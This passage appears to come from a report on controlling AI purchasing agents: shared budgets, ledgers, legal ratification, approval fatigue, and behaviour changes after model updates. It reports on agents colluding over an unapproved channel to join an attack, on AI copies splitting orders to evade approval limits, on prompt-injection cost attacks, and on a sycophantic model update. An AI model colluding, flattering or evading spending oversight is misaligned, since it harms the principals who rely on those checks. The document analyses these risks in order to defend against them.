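The arrangement that checked first exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, and the others never did. Khan had set the model to behave almost identically each time, so the runs are closer to one repeated demonstration than to 30 independent trials. A developer who tested the check-first arrangement with a cap of 69 or more would have missed the fault.

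The results also show that caution can block calls the cap could cover. A cap of 60 had room for two calls at 23 each, but two reservations of 31 come to 62, so only one agent got through. The equal split gave each agent 20, which was too little for even one call. An AI buyer would usually leave less of its cap unused, because a shop states its price before the order, whereas a model's bill depends on how much it writes.

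Khan's own contribution to the software is a budget that a program cannot copy. He wrote it in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects a program that uses the same budget twice. An ordinary program that locked the balance correctly kept to the cap just as well, but the Rust compiler enforces the rule against reuse even if the programmer forgets it.

### Sixty-three overruns

Khan also collected 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which AI agents overran a budget, drawn from public bug reports about 21 software projects. The agents spent the money on running the models, not on buying goods. One user of Anthropic's coding tool spent $235 in four days, and the largest reported loss was about $2,150.

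Many of the overruns involved no copying. The full catalogue has 110 entries, including 47 that Khan added, mostly about missing budget features. In the most common pattern, with 27 entries, an agent kept retrying something that had failed. In another 11 entries, one agent had handed a task to several others, as in the test with three agents. These counts are rough, because a second reader who sorted the entries by cause agreed with Khan only moderately.

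Some of the projects did limit the number of steps, but that is a poor substitute for a spending limit because steps vary in price. In Khan's comparison, step limits allowed overshoots of up to 1,395 per cent of the dollar cap. Tools that counted dollars did better, but they checked only after each call had returned, so they could not stop the call that exceeded the cap.

The catalogue shows that overruns recur across independently built software, but not how common they are, because Khan chose the projects partly for having complaints about cost. A further search of 20 popular projects, chosen without regard to such complaints, found similar reports in 12 of them, though only one person classified the reports. Khan also found no case in which something stopped the overrun before a user had paid, but users have no reason to file a bug report when a limit works.

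Khan tested whether a shared budget would hold in real software by adding one to Rig, an existing framework for building AI agents. Four agents running at the same time under a 5-cent cap spent a total of 4.00 cents. The budget went to whichever agent asked first, so one agent got 11 calls and another got 2. In an office, the instance buying lamps could similarly use up the money before the instance buying desks finished comparing prices. The trial covered one framework, one model provider and one kind of work, so it is evidence that a shared cap can hold among concurrent agents, but not that it usually does.

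### Splitting a budget without creating money

A system can give each instance its own part of the money instead of letting them all draw on a shared balance. This is a form of escrow, since only that instance can spend its part. An orchestrator with $1,000 that gives $400 to a sub-agent keeps $600. If the sub-agent starts two copies, they have to divide its $400 between them. All the allowances add up to $1,000 however many copies there are.

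Three recent designs follow this principle. In Wang's protocol, a sub-agent's limit comes out of its parent's remaining budget, and each purchase counts against the parent's budget too. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running AI agents that charges every cost to the program that incurred it and to all the programs above it in the chain. The software library in Sikaroudi's *Concordat* (2026) deducts a child's allowance from its parent's and forbids an unlimited child wherever the parent has a limit.

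Small errors can break a spending cap. An early version of Sikaroudi's library accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $1,000 could have given a child minus $500 and ended up with $1,500. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version.

Another error can occur when branches of a task merge. Suppose two sub-agents each report $300 left to a third, which will make the final purchases. If both reports refer to the same $300, adding them creates an extra $300 that the director never authorised. To avoid this, the system in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) tracks which dollars each instance holds, as well as how many, and does not combine overlapping allowances.

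The firm can also undo its own limit. Under Wang's rules, an agent may hold several policies, and a payment goes ahead if any one of them allows it. If the director writes a new policy with a $1,000 limit but forgets to cancel last year's $5,000 policy, the agent can still spend $5,000 wherever the old policy applies.

### When a reply goes missing

Even with correct allowances, spending can exceed the cap because computers crash and messages get lost. In an example from Zhu and Wang, adapted here to dollars, a coordinator splits $1,000 equally between instances A and B. B spends its $500. A sends a payment of $500, but the shop's reply never arrives. After a minute, the coordinator treats A as crashed and returns its $500 to the pool. B withdraws that $500 and spends it too. Then A's payment goes through, and the firm has spent $1,500.

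A longer wait wouldn't solve this. From the coordinator's side, a payment that never happened looks exactly like one whose confirmation is late. Zhu and Wang therefore forbid any refund based on time alone. Once a payment may have reached the shop, the money stays blocked until one of these things happens:

- the shop's payment system produces a signed receipt, and the ledger records the money as spent;
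- the payment system proves that it never accepted the request and will reject it if it turns up later, and the money becomes available again;
- somebody gives up on finding out, and the ledger writes the money off for good.

At every moment, the ledger has to satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

Money "in transit" is on its way from one instance to another, and neither can spend it yet. "Issued" is the original cap.

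A ledger can balance while the firm overspends. If an instance pays with a second card that the ledger doesn't cover, the ledger still adds up to $1,000. The same is true if a shop charges $600 and reports $500. Zhu and Wang therefore prove a second result, that actual charges plus the largest possible cost of all uncertain payments never exceed the cap. The proof assumes that every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the maximum charge and issues accurate receipts. An ordinary web shop that just sends an email, possibly late, doesn't meet that standard, so some of the firm's money might stay blocked for a long time.

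Two simpler safeguards don't prevent overspending. Many payment systems let a buyer attach a unique number to an order so that resending it doesn't produce a second charge, but two different orders can still use the same $500. The firm could also cancel the extra purchase and ask for a refund, but the shop may refuse or charge a fee, and the firm will have exceeded its budget in the meantime.

Zhu and Wang checked their design with programs that search through possible sequences of events in small cases. They also ran two processes and crashed them at awkward moments. The design kept spending within the budget in every test, and the tests caught a deliberately faulty version that refunded on a timeout. Zhu and Wang haven't shown that the design works with real shops and live AI models.

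### The price of a hard cap

A cap that nobody can exceed sometimes blocks purchases the principal would have wanted. Zhu and Wang prove this for systems that lose contact with each other.

Suppose the firm has $400 left in its budget, with one instance in London and another in New York. Neither has a prior claim to the money, and the connection between them fails. A request for a $400 desk then reaches London. If the firm wants its AI buyers to keep working during the failure, London has to approve the desk. Likewise, New York has to approve if the only request arrives there. If both get a request, neither can tell that the other got one, so both approve and the firm spends $800. Whatever software it uses, the firm has to accept either that an instance will sometimes refuse a purchase the budget would have covered or that spending will sometimes exceed the cap.

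The firm can divide the money in advance. If London holds all $400, New York has to refuse its desk purchase even when London wants nothing. If each holds $200, neither can buy a desk. Dividing $1,000 among 20 instances keeps total spending within $1,000, but the $50 each instance gets is too little to buy furniture.

How much this matters depends on how often the connection fails and how much harm a refused order does. An hour's delay in buying office furniture is usually harmless, so a hard cap has little downside. But when an AI delegate buys electricity or replacement parts for a hospital, a refused order could do more harm than an overspend.

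A firm might prefer to allow a small overdraft, for example by letting each instance spend up to $50 whenever it can't reach the ledger. Twenty instances could then overspend by at most $1,000 during one failure, so a firm with a $1,000 cap would have a hard cap of $2,000. This works only if the number of instances is fixed. If an instance that has lost contact can copy itself and each copy gets its own $50, the overdraft has no limit.

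### Commitments that no ledger counts

All of these methods work only if software can count what an instance uses up. They work well for money, but an AI delegate can also commit its principal in ways that cost nothing at the time.

Suppose one instance gets a discount by promising a dealer that the firm will buy chairs only from that dealer for a year. Another instance makes the same promise to a different dealer that afternoon. Neither instance has spent any money, but the firm will have to break one of the promises. Two employees could make the same mistake, but in most firms either one person handles the chair suppliers or the two would have talked to each other.

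A ledger could prevent some conflicts of this kind. Zhu and Wang's budgets can cover things other than money, such as the number of messages that disclose something to a particular recipient. The firm could likewise create a single right to promise exclusivity on chairs, which an instance would have to reserve before making the promise. But somebody has to think of the right beforehand, and the software has to recognise the promise. An instance might write in a friendly email that the firm will "come to you for all our seating from now on". A gateway that checks amounts and account numbers would let that through, and a second language model that checked the email might not detect the promise.

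Options are harder to budget for because their cost is uncertain. Suppose each of 20 instances gets a better price by promising a supplier that the firm will buy another $1,000 of stock if the supplier asks within six months. The firm has spent nothing extra but may have to pay $20,000. Reserving the whole $20,000 would tie up the money for half a year. If the firm thinks each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of asking, the expected cost is $2,000, but reserving only that much would be a mistake. The suppliers are most likely to ask when market prices have fallen and they can't sell the stock elsewhere, so they would probably all ask at about the same time.

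Disclosures that are harmless separately can be harmful together. One instance tells a dealer that the firm needs 40 desks, another asks about delivery to a new address, and a third mentions that the date can't move. A dealer who combines these messages knows that the firm is opening a large office and is in a hurry. A limit of three messages wouldn't have prevented this, and a limit of two would have stopped the firm from buying desks. Muruaga's gateway could also miss the combination if each instance had its own session.

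When the firm uses several providers, even its spending isn't counted in one place. If it buys furniture through one company's AI, travel through another's and software through a third's, with a limit of $1,000 at each, it can lose $3,000. Khan notes that a provider's spending limit can't cover purchases made through other providers. Wang's protocol has a similar gap within a single system, because it sets a separate limit for each digital currency and doesn't convert between them.

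The firm can close much of this gap by making all the providers draw on one prepaid account with $1,000 in it, so that the bank enforces the total budget. But the account limits only immediate payments. An instance could still commit the firm to more by buying on 30 days' credit or signing up for a free trial that renews at $200 a month.

### Accidental and deliberate overruns

The overruns in Khan's catalogue were accidents, as is the lost reply in Zhu and Wang's example. A shared ledger also limits deliberate overspending if every payment has to go through it, because it compares amounts regardless of motive. But somebody who wants to exceed the cap may look for a way around the ledger.

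An outside attacker can run up a victim's bill by using prompt injection to make an AI agent repeat expensive operations. Khan thinks a budget limits the damage from such attacks but doesn't offer his own software as a defence against them. A program that can call the function for creating budgets could create a new one, and an attacker could write inputs that cost more than the software estimated. Wang's protocol doesn't detect collusion between a buyer's AI and a seller's. If an attacker controlled both, the buyer's AI could spend its whole budget on overpriced goods without breaking a limit.

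The copies themselves might also work together to get around the cap. For example, eight copies with $1,000 each could divide an $8,000 order among themselves to avoid asking for approval. Separate limits depend on the copies not doing this, which might seem a safe assumption if the deployer gives them no way to communicate.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against that assumption. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that large numbers of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files through an unapproved channel. Many of them then joined the attack. A firm therefore shouldn't rely on separate caps merely because it hasn't connected its instances.

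But the incident was a break-in during a test, and METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Neither the incident nor Khan's 63 overruns show that AI buyers would pool their allowances to get around a principal's spending limit. A developer could gather the missing evidence by giving 20 instances $1,000 each, along with a task that costs $8,000 and a rule that any order over $1,000 needs approval. It could run the experiment with and without a shared message board and count how often the instances split the order instead of asking for approval.

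## Whether a principal can review what an AI delegate does at machine speed

A shared budget limits the total a firm can lose, but an AI buyer can spend the whole budget before anyone has looked at an order. An office manager works slowly enough for someone to review her orders before the budget is gone. Under the law of ratification, the firm can also accept or refuse an order after she has placed it without authority.

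The firm can choose whether to ratify an order only if the order doesn't already bind it. If a court treats the AI buyer as the firm's equipment, the firm owes the money whatever it decides. Ratification also requires that the actor was acting as an agent. According to the American Law Institute, the Ninth Circuit refused to find that several companies had ratified an unwanted text message, because the business that sent it hadn't been acting as their agent. A program can't be an agent, so ratification applies most clearly when a purchasing service runs the AI buyer and is itself the firm's agent. If the firm uses such a service and has told dealers that it won't pay for any order above $5,000, an $8,000 order binds the firm only if the firm ratifies it.

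### What ratification requires

To ratify a transaction, the firm has to know the material facts, accept the whole transaction and decide in time. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events. A director can meet these requirements for one order in a few minutes.

Suppose a fault makes the AI buyer place ten orders a second, all over the limit, for 15 minutes. At two minutes each, the director would need 300 hours to read all 9,000 orders. She can't just approve whatever the system did that morning. According to DeMott, open-ended consent is ineffective, and the principal has to specify the conduct she accepts. If the orders were identical, a one-line summary might contain everything material. If each had its own price, delivery date and returns policy, she would depend on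 the software that wrote the summary to pick out what mattered.

Accepting whole transactions is also harder in bulk, because a principal who ratifies a transaction becomes liable for the means the agent used, such as a false statement to the dealer. She could read the correspondence before ratifying one order, but if she ratified 9,000, she would be accepting responsibility for messages that nobody had read.

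The timing rules limit her chance to ratify even further. Under the Restatement, ratification comes too late once circumstances have changed so much that it would be unfair to bind the dealer, or once the dealer has withdrawn. Suppose the AI buyer orders desks at 10:00:00 and the dealer gets a better offer three seconds later. The dealer's software can withdraw immediately, and when the director opens the order at 11:00, it is too late to ratify it. In England she could still ratify, because ratification there takes effect from the original order and overrides the withdrawal. Dutch law disregards a withdrawal made to get a better deal elsewhere.

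A dealer that wants an answer can often demand one. In Germany, a principal who doesn't reply within two weeks of such a demand is treated as having refused. UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues* quotes a similar rule from the UNIDROIT principles, a set of model rules for international contracts. That rule lets the third party set a reasonable deadline. Two weeks is enough time to review one order of desks, but the director would have to read for 21 hours a day to review 9,000 orders in that time.

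The principal can't safely ignore the orders either. Once she knows of an order, her silence can count as ratification if past dealings gave the dealer reason to take silence as approval. If a firm has let 3,000 similar orders pass without comment, its silence about the next one may ratify it.

### What an error costs before someone stops it

The loss from a repeated error is roughly

E = r × t × L

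where r is the number of actions per second, t is the number of seconds until somebody stops the delegate, and L is the average loss per action.

If an AI delegate makes ten commitments a second, loses an average of $5 on each, and is stopped after 15 minutes, it loses 10 × 900 × $5 = $45,000. A person who makes ten commitments an hour, with the same average loss, makes two and a half in that time and loses $12.50. To limit the AI delegate's loss to $12.50, someone would have to stop it within a quarter of a second.

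The formula assumes that L is constant, but L can rise during the error, for example when a flood of orders pushes up the price. The time t includes noticing that something is wrong, working out which system is responsible, and turning it off.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. That August, an error in its software cost it more than $460 million. The software was ordinary code with fixed rules, so the case illustrates only the problem of speed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the failure and described it in detail in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

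Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded so it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

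In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check.

When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and set off Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion.

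Knight had several chances to prevent this or limit the damage. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

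The technicians tried to fix the fault while SMARS was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Staff noticed the problem at the opening and spent most of the 45 minutes trying to diagnose and repair it. A firm that relies on people to stop an AI delegate therefore needs to let them switch it off before they know what is wrong. Engineers would probably find it even harder to trace a fault in a language model than in Knight's code.

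### Checks before the trade

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and all of it was in force by the time of Knight's error. The rule requires a broker to check orders before they reach the market. Its controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that:

- would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit;
- are out of line in price or size, whether singly or over a short period;
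- appear to be duplicates.

The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. Because of a drafting error nobody noticed, the certificate Knight's chief executive signed confirmed only that the firm had "processes" for complying.

Knight checked orders mainly before they entered SMARS, so those checks couldn't catch a fault in SMARS itself. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Because 212 orders went in and millions came out, even a crude comparison would have revealed the fault.

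An AI buyer needs the same kind of check at the last point before money moves. The payment company's check in Google's AP2 protocol is in about the right place, but comparing each order with its mandate isn't enough to catch many orders that each look acceptable. The software also has to count recent orders and total their amounts.

The rule didn't prevent Knight's loss, because Knight hadn't built the controls the rule required. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data to set live prices. It fixed only that fault. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule. A firm that deploys an AI buyer for office furniture usually has no regulator to inspect its controls, so it is more likely to discover a gap by losing money.

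### Undoing automated trades

The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) suggests that a firm that can't stop an error in time may also struggle to cancel the resulting contracts.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the exchange's standing offers itself, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped making new offers. Six days later, so few offers were left that the exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available.

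That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, against a normal rate of about 0.04, whenever it had too little market data. In 13 trades at the fallback price, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades.

Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for cancelling the trades. Quoine's contract with users said that a completed order was "irreversible". A notice on its website reserved a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the trial judge found that the notice had never become part of the contract.

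Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake. That argument can succeed if the mistake was about a term of the contract and the other side knew about it. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening, so the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and hadn't designed it to exploit anyone's mistake. In addition, the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts.

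The majority added that people who trade through algorithms have chosen "not to bargain for a right to review, confirm or invalidate" the contracts that result. On that reasoning, a firm that wants to review its AI buyer's orders and cancel some of them must agree on that right in advance. The court's test of what the programmer knew may not suit language models, because B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, and its programmer had chosen the price himself. But the need to agree on a right to cancel doesn't obviously depend on either fact.

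Even a right to cancel is of little use if nobody can recover the money. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, set up an AI bot called Lobstar Wilde with a cryptocurrency wallet and $50,000, and told it to make $1 million. Strangers gave the bot about 5 per cent of all the tokens in a cryptocurrency that shared its name. In February 2026 a user on X asked the bot for 4 SOL, another cryptocurrency, to treat his uncle's tetanus, and it sent him all the tokens that strangers had given it.

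Reports differ on the cause. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, blames a software bug that sent about 52,439,000 tokens when the bot had meant to send 52,439. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, cites an X user's similar theory that the bot had misread a raw response from another program. The bot itself posted that it had tried to send $4, which doesn't match either account because 52,439 tokens were worth about $250.

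The value of the loss is just as uncertain. The tokens were worth about $250,000 when the bot sent them. The recipient got only about $40,000, because selling so many drove the price down, and ForkLog later valued the same tokens at $440,000. Sikder found no sign that anyone had reversed the transfer. A limit on transfer size would have helped, but a faster off switch wouldn't have, because the bot sent the tokens in a single action.

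### What people do when software asks for approval

The case for human approval assumes that a person who sees a bad commitment will usually stop it. The most detailed evidence on this comes from programming, where AI coding tools often ask for the user's approval before running a command.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding tool approve 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier figure from Anthropic was 93 per cent. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that people aren't reading the requests. To test whether they do, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work. Partway through, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

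Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A separate AI classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. The director might also spot an $8,000 chair order more easily than a programmer spots a dangerous line of code. But even if she did three times as well as the testers, she would miss more than half of the bad orders. Because of the decline over a session, asking about more orders can also lead a firm to catch fewer errors.

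*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument with two hypothetical systems, one that sends its reviewer about five actions a day to approve and one that sends about 500. The reviewer reads the five carefully but is approving by habit long before the 500th. The testers' results allow a rough calculation. Suppose an AI buyer places 500 orders, 10 of them bad, and a filter sends the director the 20 it rates riskiest, including 8 of the bad ones. If she refuses 17 per cent of the bad orders she sees, she stops 1.4 on average. If she reviews all 500 instead and her rate falls to 5 per cent after the first 50, she stops about 0.6.

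Many users respond to frequent approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and computer files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what approval would do, as when a routine-looking command ran a script containing other instructions. An AI buyer could cause the same problem by showing the director a chair's picture and price without the clause that renews the order every year.

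An attacker can also exploit a tired reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. Review may also stop working without anyone noticing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can last a long time before a serious error gets through. Until then, the firm's records show that the director approved every order, whether or not the director read them all.

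Some evidence suggests that people supervise better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. They may have rejected many of the plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they were at least reading them. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the AI more often. Interrupting can work for a coding task that takes an hour, but it is unlikely to work when an AI places ten orders a second.

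*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes ways to keep reviewers attentive, such as adding deliberate friction, rotating people between tasks, and ensuring the reviewer doesn't benefit from approving. A firm could ask the director to type in the total before she approves an order, or give the decision to someone who isn't waiting for the chairs. These steps take up more of the time the AI buyer was supposed to save, so they make most sense for a few large orders. For the rest, the firm needs software checks that can keep up with the AI. Anthropic made its classifier the default for many users in August 2026, but it misses 11 per cent of clearly dangerous commands, so it shouldn't be the only check.

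### Rate limits, price bands, holds and reversals

Four simpler controls don't require anyone to judge each order. The three incidents show how differently they perform.

| | Knight Capital | Quoine | Lobstar Wilde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Would have cut the loss greatly | Little help with 13 trades | No help with one transfer |
| Price band | Knight had one, and it missed the error | Would have blocked the trades if it had a sound price to compare | No price to check |
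| Holding period | Impractical on a stock exchange | One day might have been enough | Enough if someone had checked |
| Reversible settlement | Would have moved losses to other traders | The contract ruled it out | Hard once the recipient had sold |

A **rate limit** lowers r in the exposure formula. If the AI buyer may place only one order a minute, 15 minutes of errors at $5 each cost $75 instead of $45,000. The delay would hardly affect a firm buying furniture, but a trading firm might lose most of its business. The limit has to cover all instances together, since 600 copies that each place one order a minute still place ten a second. A rate limit also gives people time to react before a shared budget runs out.

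**Price bands** block orders priced too far from a reference price. Knight's band stopped orders more than 9.5 per cent away from the best price on the market. It couldn't stop millions of orders at ordinary prices, and it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212 that set off Power Peg. At Quoine, almost any band would have caught a price 250 times too high, but the exchange's pricing program had lost its connection to outside prices. A program without a reliable reference price should therefore stop trading. Office chairs have no public market price, so the firm would have to compare each order with its past purchases. That would catch an extra zero but probably not a price that is 20 per cent too high.

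With a **holding period**, an order doesn't become final until some time after the AI buyer places it. A hold doesn't make 9,000 orders any quicker to read, but it lets someone who notices the fault cancel them all at once. If the hold lasts h seconds, the exposure formula becomes

E = r × max(0, t − h) × L

With a one-hour hold, a director who notices the fault after 15 minutes loses nothing. If she notices after 75 minutes, the first 15 minutes of orders are final and she loses $45,000. The hold doesn't help with an error that nobody notices, such as paying slightly too much for chairs.

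**Reversible settlement** lets someone take a payment back after it has gone through, as a consumer can with some disputed card payments. It works best while the money is still where the payment sent it. The person who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them to innocent traders, so undoing the transfer would have meant taking tokens from those traders or money from the seller. A reversal can also become unfair over time. In *Quoine*, the judge refused to order Quoine to hand over the coins themselves because bitcoin had risen so much by the time of the trial that doing so would have caused it substantial hardship. And if the dealer has already shipped the chairs, someone still has to collect them after the firm gets its money back.

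### Why counterparties resist delay

A hold protects the firm at the dealer's expense because, while the offer awaits the director's consent, the firm has a free option, meaning a right to buy at a fixed price with no duty to do so.

Suppose the AI buyer agrees to buy 40 desks for $500 each, and the director has a week to confirm. During that week the market price is equally likely to rise to $550 or fall to $450. If the contract bound the firm at once, the firm would gain or lose $2,000, for an average of zero. With the right to cancel, it keeps the $2,000 gain if the price rises and buys elsewhere if the price falls. It therefore gains $1,000 on average, and the dealer loses the same amount. DeMott describes the right to ratify as an option of this kind, because the principal can see how the market has moved before deciding. The dealer may also have turned away other customers in the meantime.

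AI buyers could make this worse. People seldom have the patience to reserve desks from 50 dealers and cancel 49 of the orders, but software could do it in a minute. The dealers would then be holding stock for a customer who was never likely to buy it.

The cost of a hold depends on how long it lasts and how much the price moves. A standard approximation for the value of such an option is

0.4 × P × σ × √T

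where P is the price, σ is the typical size of price changes over a year and T is the length of the hold in years. For $8,000 worth of chairs whose price typically changes by 5 per cent a year, a one-day hold costs the dealer about $8. For $8,000 worth of a cryptocurrency that typically moves by 60 per cent a year, it costs about $100, though a 15-minute hold costs only about $10. A furniture dealer could therefore offer a day's hold quite cheaply, at least if customers didn't abuse it, while a cryptocurrency exchange would have more reason to refuse.

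The firm could pay for the hold, perhaps with a small deposit that it loses if it cancels. Alternatively, the dealer could be free to cancel too, much as American law lets a third party withdraw before the principal ratifies. DeMott thinks the principal would probably still have the better chance to speculate, and the firm might lose desks it wanted.

A narrower right would let the firm cancel only orders that broke its mandate. The signed records in AP2 could help an outside party check whether an order had exceeded the spending limit. With a $5,000 limit, the firm could cancel an $8,000 order but would have to honour a $4,900 one even if the price fell the next day. It could therefore no longer use cancellation to bet on prices at the dealer's expense.

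## Whether a mandate survives a change of model

A hold or a spending limit protects the firm no matter which model places the orders. Approval thresholds depend more on trust. A director who lets the AI buyer order a $900 desk without asking her probably does so because it has ordered sensibly for six months. If a new model replaced the old one last night, that record is weak evidence of how the buyer will order now.

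### Authority belongs to the person the firm chose

A firm that authorises an office manager to buy chairs has chosen her, usually after an interview and a reference. Under the American Law Institute's rules, her actual authority ends when she dies, and nobody inherits it. A New Hampshire statute ends an agent's authority under a power of attorney when the agent dies, becomes incapacitated or resigns, and LibreTexts' *Termination of Agency Relationship* gives a similar rule for agents generally. The manager also can't freely hand the job to a colleague, and a successor has no authority until the firm grants it.

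An AI buyer can get a new model overnight and keep everything that lets it buy, including its name, login, card and mandate. An AP2 mandate names the AI buyer's public key, which still works after the change. In March 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, this covered both ordinary chats and custom GPTs, which are assistants that users set up with their own instructions. A change can also come partway through a task. *The GPT-5.3-Codex Countdown* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post, reports that in June OpenAI moved existing GPT-5.2 conversations to GPT-5.5 without telling users first.

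Agency law does little to stop this. If the AI buyer is the firm's equipment, it never had authority that could end. If a purchasing service is the firm's agent, its authority ends when the company running the service ceases to exist or loses its powers, and changing the model causes neither. The service's terms may also reserve the right to change models, in which case the service can argue that the firm consented in advance.

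The nearest useful rule is that an agent loses actual authority when circumstances change and she should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to her acting. Suppose the service's own tests show that its new model overspends five times as often as the old one. The service should probably conclude that the firm would want to know before the new model buys anything. But apparent authority can outlast actual authority. A dealer who has filled the firm's orders for a year can't see that the model has changed, so the firm would still owe that dealer for the chairs.

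People change too. A manager gets tired, takes courses and picks up bad habits, and her firm doesn't renew her authority each time. That's a good reason not to treat every software update as ending an AI delegate's mandate. But people mostly change slowly, in front of colleagues who know them, whereas a developer can change a model for all its customers in a day. How much this difference matters depends on how much such changes alter what the model does.

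### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The researchers asked each version whether a number was prime and told it to think step by step. In the revised paper, which used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent between the two versions, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

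The first version of the paper tested only primes, and many readers took its result as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test with 500 composites. It found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". A test made up of primes would therefore make the June version look far worse. The article argued that developers often adjust a model's behaviour after the expensive first stage of training, while its underlying capabilities stay much the same.

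The revised paper still shows a fall when composites are included. The choice of numbers may explain the disagreement. The newsletter left out composites with a factor below 30 to prevent shortcuts, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites in the range, many of which are even or end in 5. The March version may have identified the easy composites and guessed at the rest. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou himself said it was very difficult to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

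The less disputed finding matters more for a mandate. The June version ignored the instruction to think step by step, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. The newsletter reproduced this result. If a firm tells its AI buyer to list three quotes before ordering, it needs the next version to keep following that instruction, not just to be able to. The result shows that an update can change how a model follows instructions, but these models are old, so it doesn't show how often updates do so now.

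### Updates that passed their tests

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a roughly day-long return to the earlier version on Monday. An AI buyer with this fault might praise a director's taste when she admired an overpriced chair.

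OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the part of training that had limited flattery. The update did well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't proactively announce it, so customers had no particular reason to run their own tests.

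In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude began to behave differently, although Anthropic had changed only the software around it. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints about Anthropic's coding tool and two related products to three changes. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. On 26 March it tried to clear old reasoning from sessions idle for an hour, but a bug kept clearing it at every later turn, so Claude continued working without its reasons for earlier choices. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It had undone all three changes by 20 April.

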